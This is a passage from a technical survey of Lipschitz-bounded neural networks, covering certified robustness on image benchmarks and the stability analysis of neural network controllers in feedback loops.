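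For classifiers, a lower slope is less attractive, since it forces the network to pass on some of every perturbation.

### Equilibrium networks as feedback loops

All the networks so far compute their layers in order. An equilibrium network instead has one group of neurons whose outputs return to their own inputs:

$$z = \sigma(Wz + Ux + b_z), \qquad y = W_oz + b_y.$$

The network computes the $z$ that satisfies this equation. The equation describes a feedback loop between a linear map and the activation, with no time variable. An ordinary deep network is a special case in which each neuron receives signals only from earlier ones.

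The loop raises the question that Zames' relations left open, namely whether the equation has exactly one solution. Consider a single neuron, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(wz + u)$. If $w < 1$, the only solution is

$$z = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(u)}{1 - w}.$$

The equation has no solution for positive $u$ when $w = 1$ or $w = 2$. When $w = 2$, it has two solutions for negative $u$, $z = 0$ and $z = -u$.

The small-gain theorem requires $|w| < 1$ because it uses only the fact that ReLU has gain 1. Using ReLU's cone, with slopes 0 and 1, relaxes the condition to $w < 1$, which is the exact limit. At $w = -5$, the neuron fails the small-gain test but is still well-behaved. Its output has a slope of only 1/6 because strong negative feedback makes it less sensitive, as in an amplifier.

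For many neurons, the condition of Ezra Winston and Zico Kolter (2020) is that $2I - W - W^\top$ be positive definite. Revay and colleagues weaken this by allowing a positive weight for each neuron. Their condition is that some positive diagonal $\Lambda$ satisfies

$$2\Lambda - \Lambda W - W^\top\Lambda \succ 0,$$

where $\succ 0$ means positive definite. Two solutions for the same input would differ by some $\Delta z$ with $\Delta z^\top\Lambda(W\Delta z - \Delta z) \ge 0$, by the neurons' sector inequalities. The condition makes the left side negative unless $\Delta z = 0$, so there is at most one solution.

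The choice of $\Lambda$ matters even for simple networks. If one neuron feeds another with weight 3 and receives nothing back, the equation has exactly one solution. But the network fails Winston and Kolter's test, which requires the square of the connecting weight to be below 4. With a suitable $\Lambda$, any connecting weight passes.

For ReLU, one can prove that a solution exists, and compute it, by repeating

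$$z \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z + \alpha(Wz + Ux + b_z - z)\big).$$

If $\alpha$ is small enough, the condition on $W$ ensures that each iteration brings any two guesses closer together in the norm weighted by $\Lambda$. With $\alpha = 1$, the iteration can fail to converge. For example, starting from zero with $w = -5$ and $u = 1$, it alternates between 0 and 1 forever, while the iteration with $\alpha = 1/6$ reaches the solution, 1/6, in one step.

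In their October 2020 preprint, Revay and colleagues also claim that solving the equation is equivalent to minimising a certain convex function. Calculation shows this is false unless $\Lambda W$ is symmetric. Suppose the second of two ReLU neurons feeds the first with weight 1, and each also receives a constant input of 1. The neurons' outputs are 2 and 1, but with $\Lambda = I$ the function is minimised at 2 and 2. The convergence argument above does not use the claim, so the conditions for a unique solution are unaffected.

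To bound the Lipschitz constant by $\gamma$, Revay and colleagues require

$$2\Lambda - \Lambda W - W^\top\Lambda - \frac1\gamma W_o^\top W_o - \frac1\gamma\Lambda UU^\top\Lambda \succ 0.$$

For the single neuron with $w = -5$ and unit input and output weights, this becomes $\gamma > (1 + \lambda^2)/(12\lambda)$. The best choice is $\lambda = 1$, which allows every $\gamma$ above 1/6, the true slope.

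Training needs no solver here either. Revay and colleagues set

$$W = I - \Psi\left(\frac{1}{2\gamma}W_o^\top W_o + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\Psi^{-1}UU^\top\Psi^{-1} + V^\top V + \epsilon I + S\right),$$

where $V$ is any matrix, $S$ is any skew-symmetric matrix, $\Psi = \Lambda^{-1}$ is any positive diagonal matrix, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. Every such $W$ satisfies the bound, and every $W$ that satisfies it has this form. In small image-classification experiments, they found only small gaps between these bounds and the largest amplification that attacks could produce.

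### Networks with memory

A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) adds a state that carries information from one time step to the next. *RobustNeuralNetworks.jl* (Barbara, Revay and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a linear system in feedback with activations. At each step, the linear system receives its state $x_t$, the external input $u_t$ and the neurons' outputs $w_t$. It produces the next state, the output $y_t$ and the neurons' inputs $v_t$, and the activation function $\sigma$ gives $w_t = \sigma(v_t)$. If $v_t$ depends on $w_t$, the network must solve an equilibrium equation at every step.

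The parameterisation guarantees contraction, meaning that two copies with different starting states converge exponentially when they receive the same input. It can also enforce an incremental quadratic constraint,

$$\sum_{t=0}^T\left(\Delta y_t^\top Q\,\Delta y_t + 2\Delta u_t^\top S\,\Delta y_t + \Delta u_t^\top R\,\Delta u_t\right) \ge 0 \quad\text{for every } T,$$

for copies that start from the same state. Different starting states add a constant. Lipschitz bounds and incremental passivity are two options in the software. Choosing $Q = -I$, $S = cI$ and $R = (r^2 - c^2)I$ turns the inequality into the incremental cone with centre $c$ and radius $r$, in the truncated norm that Zames used. A REN can therefore satisfy an incremental cone by construction as a system with memory.

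Computation limits the size of these networks. Converting the free parameters into weights requires inverting a matrix whose number of entries grows with the square of the model's dimension. Barbara and colleagues use a version in which each neuron receives signals only from earlier ones, so the neurons can be evaluated in sequence. They report that this version is much faster and performs about as well.

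The robust recurrent deep network, or R2DN, of Nicholas Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025) replaces the layer of activations with a whole 1-Lipschitz network, such as a stack of sandwich layers. The linear system then only has to satisfy a small-gain condition. Suppose that, for changes in all its signals from the same starting state,

$$\|\Delta v\|_T^2 + \frac1\gamma\|\Delta y\|_T^2 \le \|\Delta w\|_T^2 + \gamma\|\Delta u\|_T^2.$$

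The network satisfies $\|\Delta w\|_T \le \|\Delta v\|_T$, so these two terms cancel in the worst case and $\|\Delta y\|_T \le \gamma\|\Delta u\|_T$. If the linear part does not pass $w_t$ to $v_t$ within the same step, there is no equilibrium equation to solve. The designer can also enlarge the inner network without enlarging the linear system.

Small gain does not use the cone's centre. This was a serious loss for the single neuron above, but it matters less here because any map with slopes between 0 and 1 is half the identity plus half a 1-Lipschitz map, and loop shifting can move the identity term into the linear system. R2DN does lose the separate weight for each neuron in the outer test.

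### Certified accuracy on image benchmarks

A known Lipschitz constant certifies only a tiny radius if the margin is tiny. The training loss therefore has to reward large margins, for example by subtracting $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$ from the correct class's score, so that the correct class must outscore the others by at least that much. In a comparison by Brau and colleagues on one CIFAR-10 photograph, an ordinary residual network has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 is enough to erase it. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

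Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$. The newest figures come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Its network keeps its weight matrices orthogonal throughout training by multiplying them by small rotations. It mixes neighbouring pixels by shifting parts of the image instead of convolving it, and its activation takes the absolute value of some entries. The table gives accuracies in per cent on CIFAR-10. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is a Euclidean length.

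| Network | Parameters (millions) | Unperturbed | $\varepsilon = 36/255$ | $\varepsilon = 72/255$ | $\varepsilon = 108/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex potential layers | 236 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| AOL | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL | 236 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt with generated images | 512 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

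The SLL figures may be unreliable. Araujo and colleagues later announced that an implementation fault had made the numbers in their original conference paper inaccurate, and Hu and colleagues do not say which version they used.

These perturbations are small. One of length 36/255 can change a single colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.65 of a step each.

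Sandwich networks perform well for their size. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a sandwich network with 39 million parameters certified 24.7 per cent of images at a radius of 36/255, while an SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters certified 23.2 per cent. On the full ImageNet, LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters certified 41.2 per cent at the same radius. A second model, trained for a radius of 1, certified 22.4 per cent at that radius.

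Adversarial training gives higher accuracy under attack but no guarantee. Brau and colleagues give the CIFAR-10 record as 74 per cent under attack, by a model trained on 300 million generated images, but do not state the perturbation size. The usual benchmark allows every colour value to change by up to 8/255, which can add up to a Euclidean length of 1.74, four times the largest radius in the table. For Euclidean attacks of length 128/255, Zekai Wang, Tianyu Pang and colleagues reported 84.9 per cent in 2023, which is 29 points above LipNeXt's best certified figure at the slightly smaller radius of 108/255. The true difference in robustness could be smaller, because attacks can miss successful perturbations and certification can fail on robust images.

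Fewer papers report the accuracy of Lipschitz networks under attack. Meunier and colleagues attacked their smallest network with ten steps of PGD, using perturbations of Euclidean length 0.8. Under this attack on CIFAR-10, it was over ten percentage points more accurate than a network of orthogonal layers, although the two had nearly equal certified accuracies at small radii. They suggest that their network's true Lipschitz constant is well below 1 and that the certificates therefore understate its robustness.

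Randomised smoothing is the main rival among methods with guarantees, and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks the two approaches together as the state of the art for Euclidean perturbations. Smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation $s$ and the two leading classes win shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the votes, the certified radius is

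$$\frac s2\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $s = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, it is about 1.16. Brau and colleagues point out that this too is a Lipschitz certificate. After the change of scale by $\Phi^{-1}$, each averaged score has Lipschitz constant $1/s$, whatever network produced the votes.

Smoothing does far better on ImageNet because the underlying network needs no special layers. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues certified 71 per cent of images at a radius of 0.5 by removing the noise with a diffusion model before classifying. Hu and colleagues stress that each certificate needs thousands to tens of thousands of evaluations and has a small chance of being wrong, usually below 0.1 per cent. A Lipschitz certificate needs one evaluation and has no such chance of error.

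### What the guarantee costs, and why

LipNeXt's larger ImageNet model classifies 57.0 per cent of unperturbed images correctly, whereas much smaller ordinary networks exceed 80 per cent. The model trained for a radius of 1 classifies only 41.0 per cent correctly. On CIFAR-10 the loss of accuracy is much smaller, at least with generated images.

The Lipschitz bound does not by itself force this loss. Dividing all the scores of a network by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any of its decisions. For two classes, the signed distance to the decision boundary is also a 1-Lipschitz score, and its certificates are exact. The difficulty is learning a function that has large margins and also generalises to new images.

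Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz residual ReLU networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. The case of several outputs remains open. The proof weakens the explanation that the available layers cannot represent the right functions, which was plausible for ReLU stacks. Their survey also cites tests in which residual designs performed better.

Hu and colleagues blame the size of earlier models, which were kept small because enforcing orthogonality took so much computation. In their tests on 400 ImageNet classes, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. Extra depth stopped helping at 64 layers. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, however, the larger of two LipNeXt models was more accurate on unperturbed images but had lower certified accuracy at radius 108/255, 43.3 per cent against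 45.9. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

That suggests a shortage of data. With generated images added to its training set, the same 256-million-parameter model reached a certified accuracy of 54.9 per cent at 108/255, a gain of 11.6 points. With the same training, seven older ways of limiting the Lipschitz constant all scored between 52.2 and 54.5 per cent, so the choice of layer mattered much less than the additional images. But the returns diminish, and Brau and colleagues cite a measurement that each doubling of the training set adds about 5 per cent to certified accuracy. Adversarial training has a similar limit. By one fitted trend, raising its robust accuracy from 74 per cent to a plateau of about 90 would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, a billion times what the record model used.

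Part of the drop in accuracy is also a design choice, because loss functions that demand larger margins increase the number of images a network certifies at large radii but reduce its accuracy on unperturbed images. In the table, AOL certifies more images at 108/255 than either LipNeXt model trained without generated data, but it is much less accurate on unperturbed images.

### When the computed certificate is wrong

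A bound that holds by construction can still fail if the program computes a norm inaccurately. Convex potential layers set their step size from $\|W\|$, which power iteration approaches from below. If the estimate is 1 per cent too small, the step is about 2 per cent too long and the layer's gain can reach 1.04. Over the 120 convolutional layers of Meunier and colleagues' largest network, such errors could compound to a factor of more than 100. They therefore run 100 iterations per layer before certifying. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that bound the norm from above.

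When Tobler and colleagues formally verified a certifier, they exposed flaws in the reference code of an established method, GloRo. In one demonstration exploiting these flaws, the code certified a model as robust on 98.42 per cent of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than this figure allowed.

Computing the bound exactly does not guarantee robustness either, because the computer running the network rounds every number. A tiny change in the input can make the output jump from one representable value to the next, so the program can magnify small differences without limit and has no finite Lipschitz constant. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found false certificates from a verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. Someone who controls the weights can produce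 them for ordinary test images at standard radii. To fix this, Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant of the ideal network, which has no rounding, and adds a separate bound on how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere within the certified ball.

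## Neural networks as controllers in feedback loops

A neural network controller reads the state of a machine, called the plant, and computes the next command. The command changes the state that the network reads next, so the network is one element of the kind of feedback loop that Zames studied.

Suppose the plant has a single state $x$ that halves at every step without control. A network $\pi$ adds a correction, and $d$ is an outside disturbance:

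$$x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + \pi(x_t) + d_t.$$

The plant alone has gain 2, since a constant input of 1 brings the state to 2. The small-gain theorem therefore requires $\pi$ to have a Lipschitz constant below 0.5.

Now suppose the slope of $\pi$ always lies between −1.4 and 0. The small-gain test fails, because the product of the gains can be as high as 2.8. But $\pi$ has an incremental cone with centre −0.7 and radius 0.7. Loop shifting moves the centre into the plant, whose coefficient changes from 0.5 to −0.2. The shifted plant has gain $1/(1 - 0.2) = 1.25$, which it reaches when its input alternates in sign. The product is now $0.7 \times 1.25 = 0.875$, so the loop is stable.

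The same numbers limit the effect of a disturbance. A change in $d$ can change the state by at most $1.25/(1 - 0.875) = 10$ times the size of that change. The controller $\pi(x) = -1.4x$ reaches this limit, because the loop is then $x_{t+1} = -0.9x_t + d_t$, and a disturbance of constant size and alternating sign makes the state grow toward ten times that size.

A centre of −0.5 cancels the plant's own motion and leaves a pure delay with gain 1. Every radius below 1 then passes the test, so the slopes can lie anywhere strictly between −1.5 and 0.5. The range can't be any wider because a constant slope at either edge gives $x_{t+1} = \pm x_t$, so the state does not decay to zero.

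### Separating the network from its activations

For a plant with many states and a network with many neurons, a single cone around the network can be too coarse. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, kept every neuron in the test. Let $v$ be the list of inputs to all the activations and $z$ the list of their outputs. Everything else in the network is linear, apart from the biases:

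$$\begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} = N\begin{pmatrix} x \\ z \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad z = \varphi(v).$$

The matrix $N$ contains the weights and biases, and $u$ is the command to the plant, which obeys $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$. The loop is now Lur'e's problem with one nonlinearity for each neuron.

Yin and colleagues measure all signals from an equilibrium, a state at which the loop can stay at rest, so the biases cancel. If neuron $i$ stays in a sector with slopes $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ around its equilibrium value, its deviations satisfy $(\Delta z_i - \alpha_i\Delta v_i)(\beta_i\Delta v_i - \Delta z_i) \ge 0$. The loop is stable if some positive definite matrix $P$ and nonnegative weights $\lambda_i$ satisfy

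$$V(\Delta x_{t+1}) - V(\Delta x_t) + \sum_i \lambda_i(\Delta z_i - \alpha_i\Delta v_i)(\beta_i\Delta v_i - \Delta z_i) < 0, \qquad V(\Delta x) = \Delta x^\top P\,\Delta x,$$

for all nonzero pairs of vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$. The sum is never negative for the real network, so $V$ must decrease at every step. As in LipSDP, finding the unknowns, here $P$ and $\lambda_i$, is a semidefinite program.

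### Local sectors and regions of attraction

The usual sector for tanh and ReLU is bounded by lines of slope 0 and 1. This sector also contains the zero function, so the test has to cover a network whose neurons always output zero, which leaves the plant without control. Therefore, no choice of $P$ and $\lambda_i$ can certify a plant that is unstable by itself, although such plants are often the ones that most need a controller.

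The loop $x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t - \tanh(x_t)$ fails the test with the global sector. That sector includes slope 0, which would give $x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t$, and this grows. But if $|x|$ never exceeds some limit $m$, tanh stays in the narrower sector from $\tanh(m)/m$ to 1. The loop is stable if the lower slope is above 0.2, which holds for $m$ up to a threshold just under 5. States closer to zero than this threshold converge to zero, a state at the threshold stays there, and states beyond it grow without bound. In this example the local sector finds the whole region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the loop returns to its equilibrium.

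For a larger network, Yin and colleagues choose an interval for each input to the first layer and calculate which values can reach the later layers. If the outputs of one layer lie in intervals with centres $c_j$ and half-widths $r_j$, a neuron in the next layer with weights $y_j$ and bias $b$ receives an input within $\sum_j|y_j|r_j$ of $\sum_j y_jc_j + b$. This input interval determines the neuron's local sector.

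The sectors hold only while the first layer's inputs stay in their intervals. A second condition therefore requires the ellipsoid $\Delta x^\top P\,\Delta x \le 1$ to lie inside the set of states that keep those inputs in their intervals. Since $V$ decreases, a state that starts in the ellipsoid never leaves it, and the ellipsoid lies inside the region of attraction. Wider intervals allow a larger ellipsoid but also widen the sectors, so the designer must compromise.

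This guarantee covers the return to one equilibrium but does not limit the distance between two arbitrary trajectories. On inputs between −1 and 1, tanh lies in the plain sector from 0.76 to 1, but its incremental sector starts at 0.42. In the example, two nearby states move closer together at every step only if both are within about 1.44 of zero. The states 4 and 4.1 both converge to zero, but the gap between them first grows from 0.10 to 0.12.

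### Positive plants and a sector for the whole network

Some plants have states that cannot be negative, such as concentrations or population sizes. For these plants a much simpler test exists. Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami (2025), in *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems*, consider

$$\dot x = Ax + B\,\Phi(Cx),$$

where $B$ and $C$ have no negative entries and $\Phi$ is the network. Suppose that $\Sigma_1y \le \Phi(y) \le \Sigma_2y$ for every nonnegative $y$. If $A + B\Sigma_1C$ has no negative entries off its diagonal, nonnegative states stay nonnegative. They then grow no faster than the states of the linear system $\dot x = (A + B\Sigma_2C)x$. If that system is stable, so is the loop with the network. Aizerman's conjecture, which is false in general, therefore holds for this class, as earlier work by Drummond and colleagues had proved.

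Applying the result requires a sector for the whole network. Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami start with a range of nonnegative inputs and bound each layer's output above and below by multiples of the network's input. Multiplying by a positive weight keeps the upper and lower bounds in order, while multiplying by a negative weight swaps them. The method covers networks without biases.

Their example has two states and is unstable without control:

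$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -7 & 5 \\ 6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The theorem allows sectors from −3 to just below −1.276. The trained network's local sector stays within these limits for outputs $y$ between 0 and 12.2. Calculation shows that the circle criterion gives the same upper limit for this plant and does not require the lower limit of −3, so positivity does not enlarge the set of permitted controllers here, though it has the advantage of speed.

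| Method | Estimated region of attraction | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Sector for the whole network | $Cx_0 \le 5.12$ | 0.0005 |
| Quadratic function $V$, checked at sampled points | $x_0^\top P x_0 \le 32$ | 5.45 |
| Neuron sectors, as in Yin and colleagues | Smaller than either | 1.03 |

The first method is about 2,000 times as fast as the third. The second is slower than the third, although Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues conclude that both of their methods are more efficient.

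The second region is also less certain than the others. Its ellipse reaches outputs of about 16, beyond the range where the network's sector stays within the limits, so its validity depends on checking that $V$ decreases at sampled points of the boundary, which would miss a violation between the samples.

The proof of the formula behind the first region is valid when all entries of $C$ are equal, as they are here, but not for every $C$. If $C$ measured only the first state, $Cx_0$ could be zero however large the second state was, and the second state could later drive the output out of the permitted range.

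### Comparing pairs of trajectories

An equilibrium may move when the disturbance changes, and a network with biases may not have one at a convenient point. Zichen Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore compare pairs of trajectories. Their loop contains a linear plant, a feedforward network and a third element whose exact behaviour is uncertain. Let $d$ be the disturbance and $e$ the output of interest. Their full condition requires

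$$V(\Delta x_{t+1}) - V(\Delta x_t) + \|\Delta e_t\|^2 - g^2\|\Delta d_t\|^2 + \sum_i\lambda_i\,\Delta z_i(\Delta v_i - \Delta z_i) + \sigma_t \le 0,$$

with a strict inequality unless all the changes are zero. The sum runs over all neurons and uses the incremental sector from 0 to 1. The term $\sigma_t$ contains quadratic inequalities for the uncertain element, which may have memory. It can be negative at a single step, but its running total never is. Adding up the steps gives

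$$\sum_t\|\Delta e_t\|^2 \le g^2\sum_t\|\Delta d_t\|^2 + V(\Delta x_0),$$

so $g$ bounds the incremental gain. When the disturbance is absent, any two trajectories converge to each other.

Trajectories can converge to each other without settling. Wang and colleagues give the example $x_{t+1} = (0.5 + \beta_t)x_t + b$, where the uncertain factor $\beta_t$ alternates between 0.2 and 0.1. The full condition holds, but for $b \neq 0$ the state ends up alternating between about $2.76b$ and $2.93b$. If one trajectory does settle, all the others converge to the same point.

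The full condition has a row for every neuron, so a network of 5,000 layers with 50 neurons each would need a matrix with about 250,000 rows. The incremental small-gain condition replaces the neurons' inequalities with the single bound $\|\Delta u\| \le L\|\Delta\xi\|$, where $u$ is the network's output and $\xi$ combines the plant's state, the uncertain element's output and the disturbance. The size of this condition depends on the plant and on the width of the last layer. Depth matters only for computing $L$, which fast Lipschitz methods can do.

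The small-gain condition discards the cone's centre. In the scalar loop at the start of this section, the full condition can use the slopes −1.4 and 0 and gives the exact gain of 10, while the small-gain condition uses only $L = 1.4$ and fails. For larger systems, the small-gain condition also ignores which directions of the network's output affect the plant most.

The printed small-gain condition is also conservative because it fixes the weight on the Lipschitz inequality at 1, which makes the result depend on the units of $e$. For the scalar plant with $L = 0.2$ and $e = x$, the condition gives a gain bound of about 3.57, while the true worst case is 3.33. With the same output measured in units a hundred times smaller, so that $e = 100x$, the condition has no solution. A free weight would remove this dependence without making the problem noticeably larger.

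### Keeping the centre without keeping every neuron

Wang and colleagues then split the full condition into one part for the plant and one for the network. The link between them is an inequality with three adjustable matrices:

$$\Delta\xi^\top Y_1\,\Delta\xi + 2\,\Delta\xi^\top Y_3\,\Delta u + \Delta u^\top Y_2\,\Delta u \le 0.$$

The network part of the analysis has to prove this inequality, and the plant part has to show that the inequality is enough for the loop. The inequality reduces to the Lipschitz bound when $Y_1 = -I$, $Y_2 = I/L^2$ and $Y_3 = 0$. If $Y_2$ is positive definite, completing the square gives an incremental cone with the matrix centre $-Y_2^{-1}Y_3^\top$. A nonzero $Y_3$ therefore moves the centre away from zero, where small gain fixes it. For the scalar controller, $Y_1 = 0$, $Y_2 = 1$ and $Y_3 = 0.7$ give the cone with slopes −1.4 and 0.

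The split loses nothing if all the variables are optimised together, but the network part is still as large. To shrink it, Wang and colleagues use a fast Lipschitz method to fix the neuron weights $\lambda_i$ for every layer except the last. The size of the remaining problem depends on the plant and the widths of the last two layers, so a network with 5,000 layers of 50 neurons needs a matrix with only a little over 100 rows. Their algorithm then alternates between improving the pair $Y_2$, $Y_3$ and improving $Y_1$, for at most ten rounds. If it finds no certificate, the loop may still satisfy the full condition.

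The test problems were two synthetic plants, with one and five states, and a spacecraft docking problem. The docking controller adds the output of a tanh network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons to that of a standard linear controller. The table gives upper bounds on the incremental gain, so lower is better. EP-LipSDP is the slower and tighter of the two Lipschitz methods listed.

| Condition and Lipschitz method | One state, 60 layers | Five states, 60 layers | Five states, 5,000 layers | Docking |
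|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full condition | 6.41 | 7.68 | Out of memory | 1.15 |
| Reduced, EP-LipSDP | 6.46 | 7.75 | Out of memory | 1.23 |
| Reduced, ECLipsE-GC | 7.03 | 8.54 | 7.72 | 1.46 |
| Small gain, EP-LipSDP | 7.14 | 9.20 | Out of memory | 1.79 |
| Small gain, ECLipsE-GC | 8.11 | 10.73 | 10.29 | 2.08 |

With the better Lipschitz method, the reduced condition gives bounds within 3 per cent of the full condition's on the synthetic plants, at every depth where both could be computed, and within 7 per cent on docking. The small-gain bound for docking is 56 per cent higher than the full condition's. Some of that excess may come from the fixed weight. The paper reports no lower bounds on the true gains, so it does not show how loose the full condition's bounds are.

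On a laptop with 16 GB of memory, the full condition failed at 80 layers of 50 neurons. A version that uses the sparsity of the matrix gave the same bounds and failed at the same depth. ECLipsE needed more than an hour for 5,000 layers, so only its faster variants are practical at that depth. Wang and colleagues report that the reduced condition takes about as long to check as the small-gain condition. Their timings, on networks of 20 to 120 layers with 20 neurons each, include one check at the final value of $g$ but not the search for that value.

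### Known nonlinear plants on bounded sets

These methods put cones around every nonlinearity, including those the engineer knows exactly. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) uses cones only for the unknown parts. For the known parts it uses α,β-CROWN, a program that divides a box of possible values into smaller boxes and computes a lower bound for a function on each. If all the bounds are positive, the function is positive on the whole box.

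The property they certify is dissipativity. It requires a nonnegative function $V$ of the state, called a storage function, with

$$V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t) \le s(d_t, e_t).$$

The supply rate $s$ determines what the inequality guarantees. Choosing $s = g^2\|d\|^2 - \|e\|^2$ gives a gain bound, and $s = d^\top e$ gives passivity. Junnarkar and colleagues require the inequality to hold on a bounded region that the state cannot leave under any permitted disturbance. Signals are measured from an equilibrium, so the guarantee is not incremental.

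Training adjusts the controller and the storage function together. The program searches for states and disturbances that violate the conditions, much as an attacker searches for adversarial images, and uses them as training examples. When the search repeatedly finds no violation, the program expands the region. After training, α,β-CROWN checks the result.

The test plant is a pendulum that the controller has to balance upright. The motor's maximum torque is only 2 per cent more than the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. The plant and the controller have two states each, and the controller has eight neurons. In the first experiment, a disturbance of up to 10 per cent of the maximum torque acts on the pendulum. The sizes below are areas in the plane of angle and angular velocity.

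| Method | Certified area | Total time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Cones for all nonlinearities | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Direct verification, before training | 8.2 | 9 |
| Trained storage function, fixed controller | 10.8 | 36 |
| Trained storage function and controller | 12.5 | 32 |

The last area is 78 times the first. Most of the improvement comes from the verifier, which certifies 51 times the area with the same controller and storage function. Training increases the area by a further factor of about 1.5. The search for violations had found none up to an area of 13.1, so a better verifier could certify little more area for the trained controller.

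The certified gain of 100 is a loose bound, because it allows a constant disturbance at the permitted maximum of 0.075 newton metres to produce an output with a root-mean-square value of 7.5, measured in radians and radians per second. The guarantee that the state never leaves the region may therefore be more useful in practice.

The certificate also has small gaps. α,β-CROWN verifies strict inequalities, which fail at the equilibrium, so the check leaves out a ball of radius about 0.03 around it. The box that should contain the region comes from sampling, plus a margin for error. The result applies to a discrete-time model with steps of 0.01 seconds.

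The methods so far compare as follows:

| Method | Plant | Guarantee | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Linear, with an optional uncertain part | Return to one equilibrium from an ellipsoid | Pendulum, vehicle steering |
| Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues | Linear and positive | Return to one equilibrium within an output range | 2 states |
| Wang and colleagues | Linear, with an optional uncertain part | Convergence and bounded gain between any two trajectories | 5 states with 5,000 layers of 50 neurons |
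| Junnarkar and colleagues | Known nonlinear, with an optional uncertain part | Bounded gain on an invariant region | 4 states in total, 8 neurons |

So far, the nonlinear examples verified directly are smaller than the linear ones. Branch-and-bound methods must cover the whole state space with boxes, and the number of boxes can rise steeply with each additional state variable.

### Disturbances and errors in the plant model

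An error in the plant model acts through the state and so adds another feedback path, unlike a disturbance, which comes from outside the loop. Such an error can destabilise a loop whose response to every bounded disturbance stays within limits.

If the true coefficient in the scalar loop is $a$ instead of 0.5, the error adds $(a - 0.5)x$ at the same point as the disturbance $d$. The gain from $d$ to $x$ is at most 10, so by the small-gain theorem the loop stays stable if the error in $a$ is smaller than 0.1. At $a = 0.4$, the controller $-1.4x$ gives $x_{t+1} = -x_t$, which never settles. If $a$ is instead above 0.5, the loop remains stable as long as $a$ is below 1. The small-gain theorem doesn't establish this wider range because its bound depends only on the size of the error, not its sign.

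A bound $g$ on the incremental gain against disturbances thus also guarantees that the loop stays stable under model errors that enter at the same place, as long as their incremental gain is below $1/g$. For the disturbance bound itself to hold despite a model error, the test must include the error from the start. In the docking problem, the gain bound of 1.15 holds even if each thruster's force is wrong by up to 5 per cent.

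The second experiment by Junnarkar and colleagues includes model error but no disturbance. The motor's torque may differ from the command by up to 25 per cent. The trained controller's certified area is 8.1, compared with 0.80 when cones cover all nonlinearities. This increase, by a factor of about 10, is much smaller than in the disturbance experiment, and the computation took 115 minutes instead of 32. Their theorem allows both kinds of uncertainty at once, but the experiments treat them separately.

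For positive plants, the permitted error has an explicit formula. Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Stability Analysis of Positive Lur'e System with Neural Network Feedback*, write the true plant matrix as $A + D\Delta E$, where the nonnegative matrices $D$ and $E$ specify where the error $\Delta$ enters. The loop is stable if $\|\Delta\|$ is below

$$\frac{1}{\|E(A + B\Sigma_2C)^{-1}D\|}.$$

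Multiplying the absolute values of all the weights gives $\Sigma_2$. The sector runs from $-\Sigma_2$ to $\Sigma_2$ and is centred on zero, so the test can succeed only if the plant is stable without the network. A controller that stabilises an unstable plant needs a sector with a negative upper slope, such as the local one in the two-state example.

In their network example, they report a permitted error of 2.04 and instability in simulation at 3.15. The printed numbers do not support the figure of 2.04. With the stated sector from −0.91 to 0.91, every row of $A + B\Sigma_2C$ has a positive sum, so the linear system grows when all its states are equal. The theorem's assumption therefore fails, and the formula does not apply. The largest permitted upper slope for that plant is about 0.71. In a second example, without a network, the nonlinearity $-1.5y + 0.01y^3 + \sin 2y$ has slope 0.5 at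 zero, outside its stated sector from −2 to −0.48. Both discrepancies may be misprints, but the examples cannot serve as evidence for the method.

A different route to robustness is to learn a property of the plant and derive the controller from it. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity*, train networks to represent a storage function $V$ and the three coefficients of a supply rate,

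$$s(x, u) = x^\top Qx + 2x^\top Su + u^\top Ru,$$

so that $\dot V \le s(x, u)$ for every state in a bounded set and every permitted command. The coefficients may vary with $x$, and $R$ must be positive definite. Completing the square gives

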